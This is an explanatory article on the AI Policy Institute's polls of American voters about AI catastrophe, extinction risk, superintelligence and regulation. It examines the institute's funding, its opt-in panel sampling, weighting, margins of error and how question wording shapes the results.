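# AI Policy Institute polling on superintelligence and on catastrophic or extinction risk from AI

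## The institute and how its polls are made

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is a US think tank that polls American voters about artificial intelligence and argues for regulating it. Daniel Colson, who had co-founded the financial technology company Reserve, launched it in August 2023 along with the results of its first poll. In that poll, large majorities said that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe (86% or 83%; AIPI has published both figures) and that it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race (76%). Campaigners for regulation cite these figures as proof that the public takes such dangers seriously. Skeptics attribute them to the wording of the questions, the kind of people who take online surveys, or weakly held opinions.

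Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at almost all mental tasks, though pollsters define it differently or not at all. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked about AI systems "smarter than humans" without explaining the phrase (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Extinction risk is the chance that AI ends the human species. "Existential risk" also covers permanent ruin short of extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and AIPI still names all three on its home page. Two months after the statement appeared, AIPI asked voters about a close version of it.

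### An advocate that polls

Colson presented the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) as an advocate as well as a pollster. In its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, AIPI wrote that the field lacked a body to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill this role. It planned to use polling to build relationships with lawmakers and to "pressure lawmakers to take action", and it promised to advocate guardrails on the development of superintelligence. Its core mission was to demonstrate that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation, a conclusion it had adopted before running most of its polls.

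The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) now describes its work in milder terms. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on its June survey, calls the work "independent research and polling". AIPI's aims have changed less. In a 2026 appeal to donors, it defines success as "a large increase in AGI/ASI awareness in the US Congress and the public" (AGI is AI at about human level, ASI is superintelligence). The same appeal contrasts AIPI's "independent" work with narratives that industry pays for, so the word seems to mean free of industry money rather than free of a position. According to AIPI's page about itself, Colson separately runs the AI Policy Network, an advocacy and lobbying nonprofit.

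Much of AIPI's money comes from people worried about the risks it polls about. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,635,000 for AIPI from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. AIPI says the fund gave it about $2.3 million over twelve months, but the two grants it itemizes total $1,635,000. AIPI spent $1.12 million in 2025 and budgeted $3.87 million for 2026, with about a quarter of the 2026 budget for polling, research and events.

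AIPI's interest in the results of its polls does not make them wrong. Outsiders can check much of its work because it publishes toplines (the overall results, with question wording) and crosstabs (the same results broken down by group). Such checks are needed. For example, AIPI's home page now lists 82% of voters as preferring to slow AI development and 8% as preferring to speed it up, but the 2023 release gave 72% and 8%. The change is probably a copying error, but TIME repeated the higher figure in 2024.

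An advocate has more freedom in choosing the questions. A single-statement question presents one claim and asks whether the respondent agrees. AIPI used this format in June 2026 to ask about a guaranteed "off switch" for powerful AI. The format tends to overstate support for the claim because some people agree with whatever statement they are shown, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. A forced-choice question has the respondent pick between stated options, usually with "not sure" allowed. AIPI used this format to ask people to choose between required government review of AI models and voluntary review. Neither format measures salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they are not prompted about it, when they rank it against other issues, or when they vote. AIPI conceded at its launch that AI was less salient than other topics.

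### Finding respondents and weighting them

The polling company Gallup divides samples by how people get into them. In probability-based sampling, researchers draw at random from a list that covers the population, such as home addresses. Companies that run opt-in panels recruit through advertisements and membership lists, and most let people sign up uninvited. AIPI has relied on opt-in panels of rather different kinds.

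YouGov, a large online polling firm, fielded the early polls, which surveyed 1,001 voters from July 18 to 21, 2023, and 1,118 from September 2 to 6. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) announced the second poll in *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. YouGov's *Methodology* explains that the company runs its own panel, records members' demographic details when they join, and allows only the members it invites to take each survey. For *AI and Jobs* (2023), one of its own surveys that July, YouGov used sample matching. It drew a random target sample of the population, balanced by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration, and then looked in its panel for members who resembled the people drawn. Its procedure for AIPI was presumably similar.

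By June 2026 AIPI was running the survey itself. It reached 1,007 likely voters in two days through Cint, which runs a marketplace where survey-makers buy access to other companies' panels. Cint reports having more than 800 suppliers with over 4,600 panels in *ESOMAR 36*, its answers to a research association's standard questions. The suppliers recruit people in their own ways and invite them by email, text message, app notification or a web page of paid surveys. Cint screens for fraud, partly by capping how many surveys one person can finish in an hour or a day. AIPI does not say which suppliers it bought from.

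Poll respondents never quite match the electorate, so pollsters weight the results, counting some respondents more than others. AIPI weighted the June 2026 sample to targets for gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) gives the raw counts, and the toplines give the weighted shares. AIPI interviewed 185 Black voters, 18% of the sample, and 55 Hispanic voters, 5%. After weighting, each group made up 11%, so the average weight was about 0.6 for Black respondents and about 2 for Hispanic respondents. Another 184 respondents had not voted in 2024 or were unsure whether they had, and weighting cut their share from 18% to 5%.

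Pollsters also include attention checks, questions that anyone reading properly should get right. YouGov removes respondents who fail its quality controls, while AIPI keeps those who fail its checks but gives their answers less weight. AIPI's method note doesn't describe the checks or give the size of the reduction.

### What the margin of error covers

The margin of error measures how far a poll result is likely to be from the truth because of chance in who was sampled. If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly drawn respondents gives an answer, the margin at the usual 95% level is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly ($p = 0.5$), at $0.98/\sqrt{n}$. Pollsters generally publish that widest figure for the whole survey.

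Weighting widens it further. A sample in which some people count double and others hardly at all carries less information than its size suggests, so statisticians replace $n$ with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+s^2}, \qquad \text{margin} \approx \frac{0.98}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the weights when they average one. In YouGov's *Policy Support*, a January 2026 poll of 1,131 people, the weights had a standard deviation of 0.951. That gives about 594 effective respondents and a margin of 4.0 points, which matches the ±4 that YouGov published.

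Solving the same formula for sample size gives the effective size of AIPI's samples. AIPI published a margin of ±3.3 points for July 2023, which implies an effective sample of $(0.98/0.033)^2$, or about 880. For June 2026 it published ±4.2 points, which implies $(0.98/0.042)^2$, or about 540. These figures assume that the published margins account for weighting, which seems likely because a simple random sample of 1,000 would have a margin of ±3.1 points. The table also includes the second YouGov poll and a larger AIPI survey reported in the AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026).

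| Poll | Sample source | Respondents | Published margin | Implied effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | YouGov | 1,001 | ±3.3 | about 880 |
| September 2023 | YouGov | 1,118 | ±3.2 | about 940 |
| January 2026 | Web panels | 2,830 | ±2.4 | about 1,670 |
| June 2026 | Web panels via Cint | 1,007 | ±4.2 | about 540 |

Correction thus reduced the effective size of the June 2026 sample by nearly half, compared with about an eighth for the July 2023 sample. This is a real loss of precision, but it does not by itself mean the panel is bad. The January 2026 YouGov poll also lost almost half, as did a survey that used a randomly drawn panel. AP-NORC's *May 2023 Methodology* (2023) reports 1,680 respondents and a margin of error of ±3.4 percentage points for that survey, which implies an effective sample of about 830.

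Sampling error hardly affects the headline results. With an effective sample of 540 respondents, a result of 86% has a margin of error of about three points. Comparisons between groups are much less certain. In June 2026, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted the off switch, but a gap of up to seven points could be due to chance if weighting reduced each party's effective sample by the same proportion as the full sample.

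Strictly, the margin-of-error formula applies only to random samples, and opt-in panels are not drawn at random. Even for a perfect random sample, it covers only random sampling error. According to YouGov, any survey can also be skewed by question wording, differences in who tends to take surveys, and respondents who answer to look good. Wording can easily shift results by more than the margin of error. In June 2026, support for banning local data centers moved by 19 points when AIPI changed only the alternative offered.

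Bias from who joins survey panels is harder to detect. Weighting can correct only for the traits a pollster weights on, and AIPI does not weight on time spent online or interest in technology. If people who take surveys for small rewards feel differently about AI from other voters of the same age, race, education and politics, the results would be biased, and a bigger sample would not fix that. The direction of the bias isn't obvious, because these people might be more comfortable with software than other voters are, or more worried that it will take over the online work they do.

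### The case against opt-in panels

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, runs opt-in polls to study how well they work but does not use opt-in samples for its regular polls. Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods, explains in a May 2026 *Q&A* that anyone can join an opt-in panel under a false identity, and that rewards give people a motive to do so repeatedly. Kennedy calculates that someone running five AI bots, each taking 200 surveys a day for $1 per survey, could make $30,000 a month. A cheat on Pew's panel, where members have one account each and must wait for invitations, would make about $22. Opt-in polls therefore attract "bogus respondents", who click through without trying to answer truthfully and tend to say yes.

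Pew's most relevant evidence is a November 2024 survey of 11,114 adults from Lucid Marketplace, a business that Cint bought in 2021 (Mercer 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*). Trap questions asked whether people used a social network that does not exist, received payments from a federal agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station, or had served on a rare class of icebreaker. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one. Before any screening, 7% of the sample also answered yes to ten or more of 15 ordinary yes/no questions, which almost no honest person would do. After Mercer removed everyone who had said yes to a trap question, that figure fell to 1%.

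Forced-choice questions were also affected. Across 13 questions, an answer gained an average of seven points when it was listed first, and still gained three after the trap screening. A pollster can cancel most of this effect by shuffling the options. AIPI reports "neutral ordering" in its June 2026 method note but does not say whether it shuffled them.

Even if 18% of the first poll's respondents were bogus and all of them agreed that AI could threaten the human race, agreement among the rest would still have been 71%, compared with 76% overall. Bogus answers distort small percentages far more. If 7% of a sample says yes to everything, a view that 5% of honest respondents hold comes out at 12%. Kennedy acknowledges that opt-in polls can come close to random-sample polls on the opinion of all adults, but says they can go wrong on young people and on rare beliefs and behaviors. Mercer's traps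 caught self-described Hispanic respondents far more often than white ones, probably because many bogus respondents claim to be Hispanic. AIPI's 55 Hispanic respondents, each counting double on average, are therefore the least trustworthy part of the June 2026 sample.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) says it checked its method in 2023 by commissioning YouGov to ask the same target population a set of its questions in identical words, and that the results "tracked closely across items". AIPI gives no figures or link for the study, and the data do not appear to be public. It also doesn't say which panels it compared with YouGov's, so the result may not apply to the Cint suppliers it used in 2026. Publishing the study would not show whether the samples were representative, because YouGov's panel is also opt-in and both could be missing the same people. Repeating the questions on a randomly drawn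 panel would be a much stronger test of AIPI's sampling, but it would not test the questions themselves, because leading wording would influence respondents in both surveys.

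## What voters say when shown a single statement about the danger

In August 2023 the AI Policy Institute announced that 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. That figure includes the 33% who called such an event only somewhat likely. The other 53% called it very likely (25%) or extremely likely (28%). Of the remaining voters, 7% said it was not at all likely and 7% were presumably unsure. The breakdown comes from *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalog that AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, kept updating until 2024.

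That scale has three answers that call a catastrophe likely, to varying degrees, and one that rules it out. A voter who thought a catastrophe was possible but unlikely had no good answer, and "somewhat likely" was the closest one that didn't rule it out. So the 33% who chose it probably held quite different views.

The 76% figure comes from a similar scale, but one that measured concern. AIPI's release says these voters believe AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. According to AI Impacts, respondents rated how concerned they were about such a threat: 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very, 33% somewhat and 18% not at all. Concern is weaker than belief, since someone who puts the chance of human extinction at one in a hundred might well be somewhat concerned about it. In the same poll, only 55% agreed that they felt afraid of AI, so at least a fifth of the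 sample reported some concern about human extinction without agreeing that they were afraid of AI.

AIPI also showed voters the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Seventy percent agreed with it, 11% disagreed, and 19% did neither. A month earlier, the research group Rethink Priorities had found 59% agreement among adults. The statement is about making the risk a priority, which even a small chance of extinction would justify, so agreeing with it does not require thinking extinction likely. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which most people already take seriously, may also make the statement harder to reject.

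### What "could" leaves out

On the catastrophe question, voters rated how likely it was that AI could cause a catastrophe. A voter who doubted that it ever would might still answer "extremely likely" because it obviously could. The statement also gave no date or size for the event, which might be anything from a regional blackout to the death of millions.

When pollsters ask for a number, the answers are much less dramatic and vary widely between polls. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares two polls from that year that asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction within roughly a century. The median answer was 1% in one and 15% in the other. The report calls such results "striking but misleading" and argues that people's real estimate, if they have one, must be well below 15% because they see several other risks as bigger. That doesn't quite follow,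 since someone who gives AI 15% may give nuclear war 30%. But the gap between the two medians is a good reason not to treat any of these numbers as a settled belief. The 76% also doesn't represent the share of voters who expect AI to cause human extinction.

Views on timing also seem loosely held. In the July poll, 54% expected human-level AI within five years. AI Impacts finds this hard to reconcile with people's other views, since most did not expect AI to automate their own jobs soon.

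### Two sets of numbers

The launch release gives both catastrophe figures, 83% in its opening line and 86% in its list of findings, and the AI Policy Institute's home page uses 83%. Rounding could change the sum of the three published answers by at most 1.5 percentage points, so 83% cannot be their sum. It may be a typo or a figure left over from an earlier weighting of the data. The difference is too small to affect any argument about public opinion.

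On slowing AI, the home page gives 82% and the release gives 72%. The home page probably has the right number. AI Impacts lists two separate questions. In one, voters read brief arguments and then chose between going "slowly and deliberately" (82%) and speeding up development (8%). In the other, 72% wanted to slow AI development and deployment and 12% wanted to speed them up. AIPI's release paired 72% with 8%, which seems to mix the majority from the second question with the minority from the first. But the records don't fully agree. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, an article about a different poll, repeats the 72% and 8% and gives 72% and 15% for a more detailed version of the question.

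The press reported both numbers from the day of the launch. Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* reported the 82%, and The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* gave the 72%. The Washington Examiner also reported that 7% thought a catastrophe "unlikely", but those voters had picked the much stronger "not at all likely".

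If AI Impacts reports the wording correctly, AIPI's home page misdescribes the 82% as voters who prefer "slowing down" AI. Someone happy with the current pace could easily have chosen the option of going slowly and deliberately. The 72% figure is a better measure of how many voters wanted a slowdown.

### Preventing superintelligence

In September 2023 AIPI asked whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. Sixty-three percent agreed, 16% disagreed and 21% did not know. AIPI gave the result exclusively to the news site Vox. The result does not appear in *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, AIPI's first press release from that month's survey, or in its second release six days later.

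The result is usually paraphrased without a definition of superintelligence, so it is unclear what voters had in mind. Some people think AI is already smarter than humans. AI Impacts cites three polls from 2023 in which 6%, 10% and 22% of people said so, although some of the 22% may have been thinking of intelligence in the abstract. To a voter who believes this, "preventing" superintelligence would mean getting rid of something that already exists.

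Other results from September are consistent with the 63%. The AI Policy Institute reported that 67% of voters wanted to restrict how powerful AI models could become. Voters were more divided when they had to choose which threats to focus on. 46% chose powerful unknown threats, 22% chose weaker threats that are known and near, and almost a third chose neither.

Sigal Samuel wrote the Vox article, "AI that's smarter than humans? Americans say a firm 'no thank you.'" Peter Biles quotes a long passage from it in his Mind Matters commentary, *New Poll Says Most People Don’t Want “Super AI”*. Samuel grants that superintelligence might bring cures for diseases and cleaner energy, but writes that Americans have seen what social media did and now doubt that new technology is good by default. They also hear the heads of AI companies predict mass unemployment.

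Samuel's central argument was that the public should consent to the direction of the technology, though voters can leave the details to others. Most debate over superintelligence concerns how to control it and skips whether to build it, which a few chief executives have decided for everybody else. Samuel cited the Roman maxim that what touches all should be decided by all, and offered the treaties on nuclear weapons and outer space as precedents for deciding together. Samuel answered the objection that nobody sought consent for the printing press or the telegraph by saying that earlier societies had no practical way of asking.

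The consent argument holds that companies should not build superintelligence without the public's agreement. It requires only evidence that the public has not agreed, which is a weaker claim than the headline's. The poll does support this weaker claim, because only 16% rejected the idea of preventing superintelligence, and the 21% who did not know can hardly have consented to it. But it is poor evidence of firm opposition, since many respondents had probably never thought about the subject before seeing the question. The principle also applies to people outside the sample, as superintelligence would affect people everywhere and AIPI polled only American voters.

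A version of the same argument returned in 2025 with different evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organized a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and has public support. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* cites a new poll to show that this support is missing. The institute had itself surveyed Americans that October, and its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* describes the survey as the first large public one, to the institute's knowledge, to deal specifically with AGI and superintelligence. AIPI had asked about superintelligence two years earlier, but among many other topics.

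Campaigners still use AIPI's July 2023 results, but selectively. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt work on the most powerful AI, includes the 83% and the mismatched pair of 72% and 8% in its list *Polls and surveys*, and attributes them to YouGov. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, draws on five AIPI polls. It includes the 72% who favor slowing AI and the 82% who don't trust tech executives to regulate themselves, but omits every figure on catastrophe, extinction and superintelligence.

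### The 2026 statements about control

By June 2026 AIPI was asking voters about control. The AI Policy Institute showed them three statements and let them agree, disagree or say that they were not sure:

- As AI systems become more powerful there is a "serious risk of losing control" of them, and Congress should ensure that this risk is addressed.
- AI companies should not build systems "smarter than humans" until they can demonstrate that they can control them.
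- The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch".

More than 80% of voters agreed with each statement. The AI Policy Institute put the off-switch result, 86%, on the cover of its report. That result is easy to confuse with the 2023 catastrophe figure, which is also 86%.

The table sets these answers beside single-statement results from 2023. The last column covers everyone who took neither side.

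| Statement | Poll | Agree | Disagree | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | June 2026 | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| Loss of control is a serious risk; Congress should ensure it is addressed | June 2026 | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies show control | June 2026 | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Tech executives can't be trusted to self-regulate | July 2023 | 82% | 13% | 5% |
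| Extinction risk should be a global priority | July 2023 | 70% | 11% | 19% |
| Regulation should prevent superintelligence | September 2023 | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Stopping or significantly slowing AI would be good | July 2023 | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| "I feel afraid of artificial intelligence" | July 2023 | 55% | 39% | 6% |
| Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | July 2023 | 49% | 25% | 26% |

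Voters agreed most with statements that seemed to require no sacrifice, such as one calling for an off switch. AIPI did not say who would control the switch, what it would cost, or whether anyone knows how to guarantee that one would work. A pause backed by law would require an obvious sacrifice, and just under half of voters supported it.

The statement about Congress combines two claims, and voters had to accept or reject them together. This applied both to voters who think the risk is small but want Congress to look into it and to those who think the risk is serious but distrust Congress. The 84% therefore does not cleanly measure support for either claim.

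Because the second statement includes a condition, people who hope companies will build superintelligence soon and expect them to manage the control problem can agree with it, as can people who think control is impossible and want a permanent ban. The statement is a much softer demand than preventing superintelligence, so the rise from 63% in 2023 to 82% in 2026 is not evidence that opinion hardened.

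### How much of the agreement is habit

Some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown, which raises all of these percentages by an unknown amount. AIPI could have measured this effect by showing half the sample an opposite statement, such as that companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans before proving they can control it. Its published questions include no such test.

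One can still ask how large the effect would have to be. If $A$ percent agree and $D$ percent disagree, the two sides are really tied when

$$x = \frac{A - D}{2}$$

points of the agreement come from people who actually disagree. For the statement on AI smarter than humans, $x$ is 37 points. It is 29.5 for the extinction statement and 23.5 for preventing superintelligence. In the opt-in sample that Mercer studied for Pew, about 7% of respondents said yes to nearly everything. Honest respondents can lean toward yes too, but a lean big enough to hide an even split seems very unlikely. Respondents were also clearly willing to disagree, since 39% rejected the statement about feeling afraid.

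Some people with no opinion will tick "agree" rather than admit they don't know. If such people accounted for 14 points of the 63% support for preventing superintelligence, true support would be 49%, which is short of a majority but still well ahead of opposition.

People also readily agree with any mild call for caution. In *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management*, a report by the AI governance research center GovAI, 91% of Americans agreed that AI is a technology that requires careful management. AIPI's control statements are more specific, but they also present only one side. In the same June 2026 survey, AIPI gave voters an argument for and against each of seven proposals before asking their view. Support ranged from 55% to 71% and opposition from 13% to 26%. The proposals differ from the control statements, so the lower support can't all be attributed to hearing the other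 side. Still, the closest match, a bill requiring safety tests before release, got 71% support, 13 points less than the statement about Congress and loss of control.

The low rate of disagreement is harder to explain away than the size of the majorities. Only 6% to 8% disagreed with the control statements, even though disagreeing took one click and "not sure" was available. Party also made little difference. In July 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans reported concern about AI threatening the human race. In June 2026, the parties were one point apart on the statement about AI smarter than humans and five points apart on the other two. The June respondents did split by party on Donald Trump's performance as president, with 81% of Republicans approving compared with 5% of Democrats.

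Colson saw a "broad consensus" in the 2023 results. That may be right, but voters in different parties also tend to give similar answers when their leaders have not yet taken a public position. There was some sign of this in June 2026. When AIPI made voters choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful systems, 73% of Democrats chose the ban, compared with 56% of Republicans.

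Age divided voters more than party did. Among people 65 and over, 94% wanted the off switch and 2% did not. Among those under 35, 74% wanted it and 13% did not. Part of that gap may come from careless or bogus respondents, because opt-in polls are least reliable with young adults.

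## What voters choose when policies compete

A voter can agree with a single policy statement without rejecting any other policy. In June 2026, AIPI also asked voters to choose between policies. Three questions compared three approaches to advanced AI, two at a time, and the same 1,007 people answered every question.

The AI Policy Institute briefly described each approach. With no regulation, AI companies would face no new requirements, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Mandatory standards, which the questionnaire called "regulatory guardrails", would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models to address extreme risks, including AI that helps someone make bioweapons and AI that evades human control. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved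 them safe.

| Pairing | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards / no regulation | 78% / 8% | 82% / 7% | 77% / 9% |
| Ban / no regulation | 63% / 17% | 73% / 11% | 56% / 24% |
| Standards / ban | 66% / 21% | 64% / 26% | 69% / 18% |

The first result looks stable, as the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports almost the same split among voters in states with competitive Senate races (81% to 6%) and in toss-up House districts (81% to 8%). The second divided the parties more than AIPI acknowledges. In its June report, AIPI calls an 11-point difference over export controls the widest partisan gap in the study, but the parties are 17 points apart on the ban in its crosstabs.

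The ban won 63% against no regulation but only 21% against standards, which won 66%. At least $63 - 21 = 42\%$ of the sample therefore chose the ban in the first pairing but not in the second. Most of these people switched to standards rather than becoming unsure. At least $63 + 66 - 100 = 29\%$ of the sample chose the ban over no regulation and then standards over the ban.

The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% as a refusal to leave AI unregulated more than a call for a ban. Colson had taken a similar view in 2024, telling TIME that voters do not see stopping AI as an option and want "some third way". The figures support this interpretation, since at least 42% of the sample chose the ban only when standards were not offered, compared with at least 9% for no regulation. Men account for most of that second group. Their support for no regulation rose from 10% to 26% when the alternative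 changed from standards to a ban, while women's rose from 7% to 10%.

The 66% who chose standards over a ban may have done so partly because of what the standards promised. The standards would protect a voter who worries about losing control of AI, provided that someone knows how to write them and companies can meet them. AIPI notes in the same report that researchers still treat reliable shutdown as an open problem. In effect, the standards option assumes a solution to that problem, while the ban would last until one was found. This may partly explain why so few voters preferred the ban, even though 82% of the same sample agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans before showing they can control it.

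Voters without a college degree were about twice as likely as graduates to choose the ban over standards (25% compared with 13%), but 63% of each group chose the ban over no regulation.

Support for a ban on local data centers also fell, from 57% to 38%, once AIPI offered standards for the AI systems inside them. That ban kept two-thirds of its support, compared with one-third for the ban on more powerful AI. More opponents of data centers may have stuck with a ban because standards for AI do nothing about noise or electricity bills.

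The 63% support for the ban is not comparable with the 63% who agreed in September 2023 that regulation should prevent superintelligence. In 2023 voters could reject the statement without endorsing anything else, whereas in 2026 the only alternative to the ban, apart from "not sure", was no regulation. The 2026 ban was also explicitly temporary and covered systems far short of superintelligence. Even a single word can change what such a question measures. TIME cites another AIPI poll in which 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans wanted policy to prevent AI from "quickly" reaching superhuman capabilities, which someone who wants superhuman AI to arrive slowly could also support.

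### What the questions left out

The AI Policy Institute writes in its method note that it paired each option with its strongest objection and used split samples to try several questions in different framings. The published questionnaire doesn't support this account for the three pairings.

Each pairing asks "Which approach to AI regulation would you prefer?" and then gives the options without arguments for or against them. The standards option names two frightening things it would address but no costs. The no-regulation option mentions no benefits, such as faster drug discovery or staying ahead of China, although AIPI's report lists both as arguments made by skeptics of regulation.

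The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings, and it presents this range as the result of split-sample tests, in which each version of a question goes to a random part of the sample. Two versions would then get about 500 answers each. But AIPI's crosstabs show 1,006 or 1,007 answers for each of the eight framings, so practically everyone answered them all. Either AIPI misdescribed the design or it ran split samples that don't appear in the published results.

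People who have just backed oversight in one question may want to be consistent in the next. If respondents saw the questions in the published order, they had read about bioweapons, cyberattacks and nuclear attacks, and had just said whether losing control of AI was a serious risk, before they reached the pairings. Split samples would have kept the framings apart but made the 42% calculation impossible.

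Six of the eight framings included an argument on each side. In those six, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 71%, and oversight won by at least 5 to 2 each time. In the two framings without arguments, 78% chose standards over no regulation and 65% chose required review over voluntary review. The policies differ from question to question, so the missing arguments can't explain the whole difference. Most voters seem to prefer some binding rules to none, and 78% seems to be near the highest support a pollster could get by asking about it.

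The ban is harder to judge because AIPI never tested it against the obvious objection that China would carry on without one. When AIPI included that objection in a June question about shared international safety standards, support was 55%, the lowest for any proposal it asked voters to support or oppose. The objection would presumably reduce support more for a ban that bound only American companies.

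Some evidence suggests that voters would support AI restrictions despite competition with China. In a June 2024 AIPI poll reported by TIME, 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. When the choice was between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be first, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. But AIPI described that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which many people who want the United States to be first would also favor.

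### Slower, or stopped

An earlier AIPI survey shows how much responses can depend on the answers offered, even among the same people. AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* gives results for 1,053 people on May 3, almost certainly in 2024, since AIPI had not launched by May 2023 and weighted this sample to the 2020 election.

When AIPI asked whether AI progress should be going faster or slower, 83% said slower and 17% said faster. Respondents could not answer that the pace was about right or that they didn't know. In the same survey, 50% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure. At least 33% of the sample therefore chose "slower" without agreeing that a stop or a significant slowdown would be good. Some of them presumably wanted a mild slowdown, and others may have been content with the current pace. The 50% doesn't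 measure support for stopping AI, because the statement combines stopping with slowing, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans favor only slowing.

The May survey also repeated a question about which threats regulation should focus on, and this question bears more directly on catastrophic risk. Fifty-three percent chose "more dangerous but unknown threats", 19% chose "weaker but known threats" and 28% didn't know. AIPI's labels strongly favor the first answer because they assume that the unknown threats are real and more dangerous. People who want to regulate present harms such as bias and misinformation generally don't consider those harms the weaker problem, and many of them doubt that the unknown threats are real or think that nobody can usefully regulate them yet.

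The arguments that came before the question were also uneven. Respondents read that people who favor focusing on known threats dismiss work on unknown ones as "a fool's errand". They then read about both a danger and a remedy, that AI could be catastrophic and that the government can require strict safety checks even for future models. The result is weak evidence that voters rank speculative catastrophes above present harms.

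This question is a good example of the long AIPI questions that critics say favor caution, but its length doesn't seem to be the cause. The most lopsided result in the May survey came from one of its shortest questions, the choice between faster and slower. The one-line control statements of June 2026 also produced lopsided results. Any slant comes from the outcomes AIPI promises under each option and the names it gives the options.

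### One bill, two polls

AIPI's best answer to its critics was a poll on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of large AI models to follow safety protocols, undergo audits and certify their compliance. After critics questioned earlier polls that showed wide support for the bill, Colson wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. They surveyed 1,018 likely California voters on September 13 and 14. AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with majorities in favor among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

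Their main question described the bill and gave each side's argument. Opponents feared it would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies. Supporters feared future models would help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

A rival poll had produced the opposite result a month earlier. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Rosenblatt (2024) reported that 28% of 1,005 likely voters supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The polling firm Bold Decision, where Rosenblatt is a partner, had interviewed them online from August 9 to 12. The memo names no client. Respondents read that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such rules could drive jobs out of California. They read no argument in favor of the bill. In the previous question, they had read that AI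 could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

| Question on SB 1047 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI and Ball: description with each side's main argument | 62% | 25% |
| AIPI and Ball: which side's arguments voters agree with more | 54% | 28% |
| AIPI and Ball: same choice, with prominent backers and critics named | 48% | 33% |
| Bold Decision: description with arguments against only | 28% | 46% |

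Public opinion is very unlikely to have moved 34 points in a month. Part of the difference may come from the answer options, since Bold Decision let people say they were neutral and 26% did, but most of it must come from the wording. The jointly written question is the better guide to what voters think after hearing from both sides, because an opponent of the bill helped write it. The rival result is more like a forecast of what voters might say after hearing only from the bill's opponents, and even in that poll less than a majority opposed the bill.

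The joint poll also suggests that early majorities for AI regulation can shrink once a real campaign begins. The lead for the bill's supporters fell from 37 points to 26 when voters weighed a longer list of arguments, and to 15 when they learned who was on each side. These figures don't measure persuasion exactly, because siding with a list of people isn't quite the same as supporting a bill. Ball was involved only in this poll, which was about SB 1047, a bill on safety requirements. Nobody from the other side has similarly helped AIPI word its questions on extinction or superintelligence.

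### A pledge with the president's name attached

In the fall of 2026, AIPI polled on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) had signed on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump ordered the federal government on the same day to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". The accord therefore concerns AI in general, despite its name, and support for it is weak evidence of what people think of superintelligence in the usual sense.

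The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the standards include protections against AI gaining unintended access to other systems, and that Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

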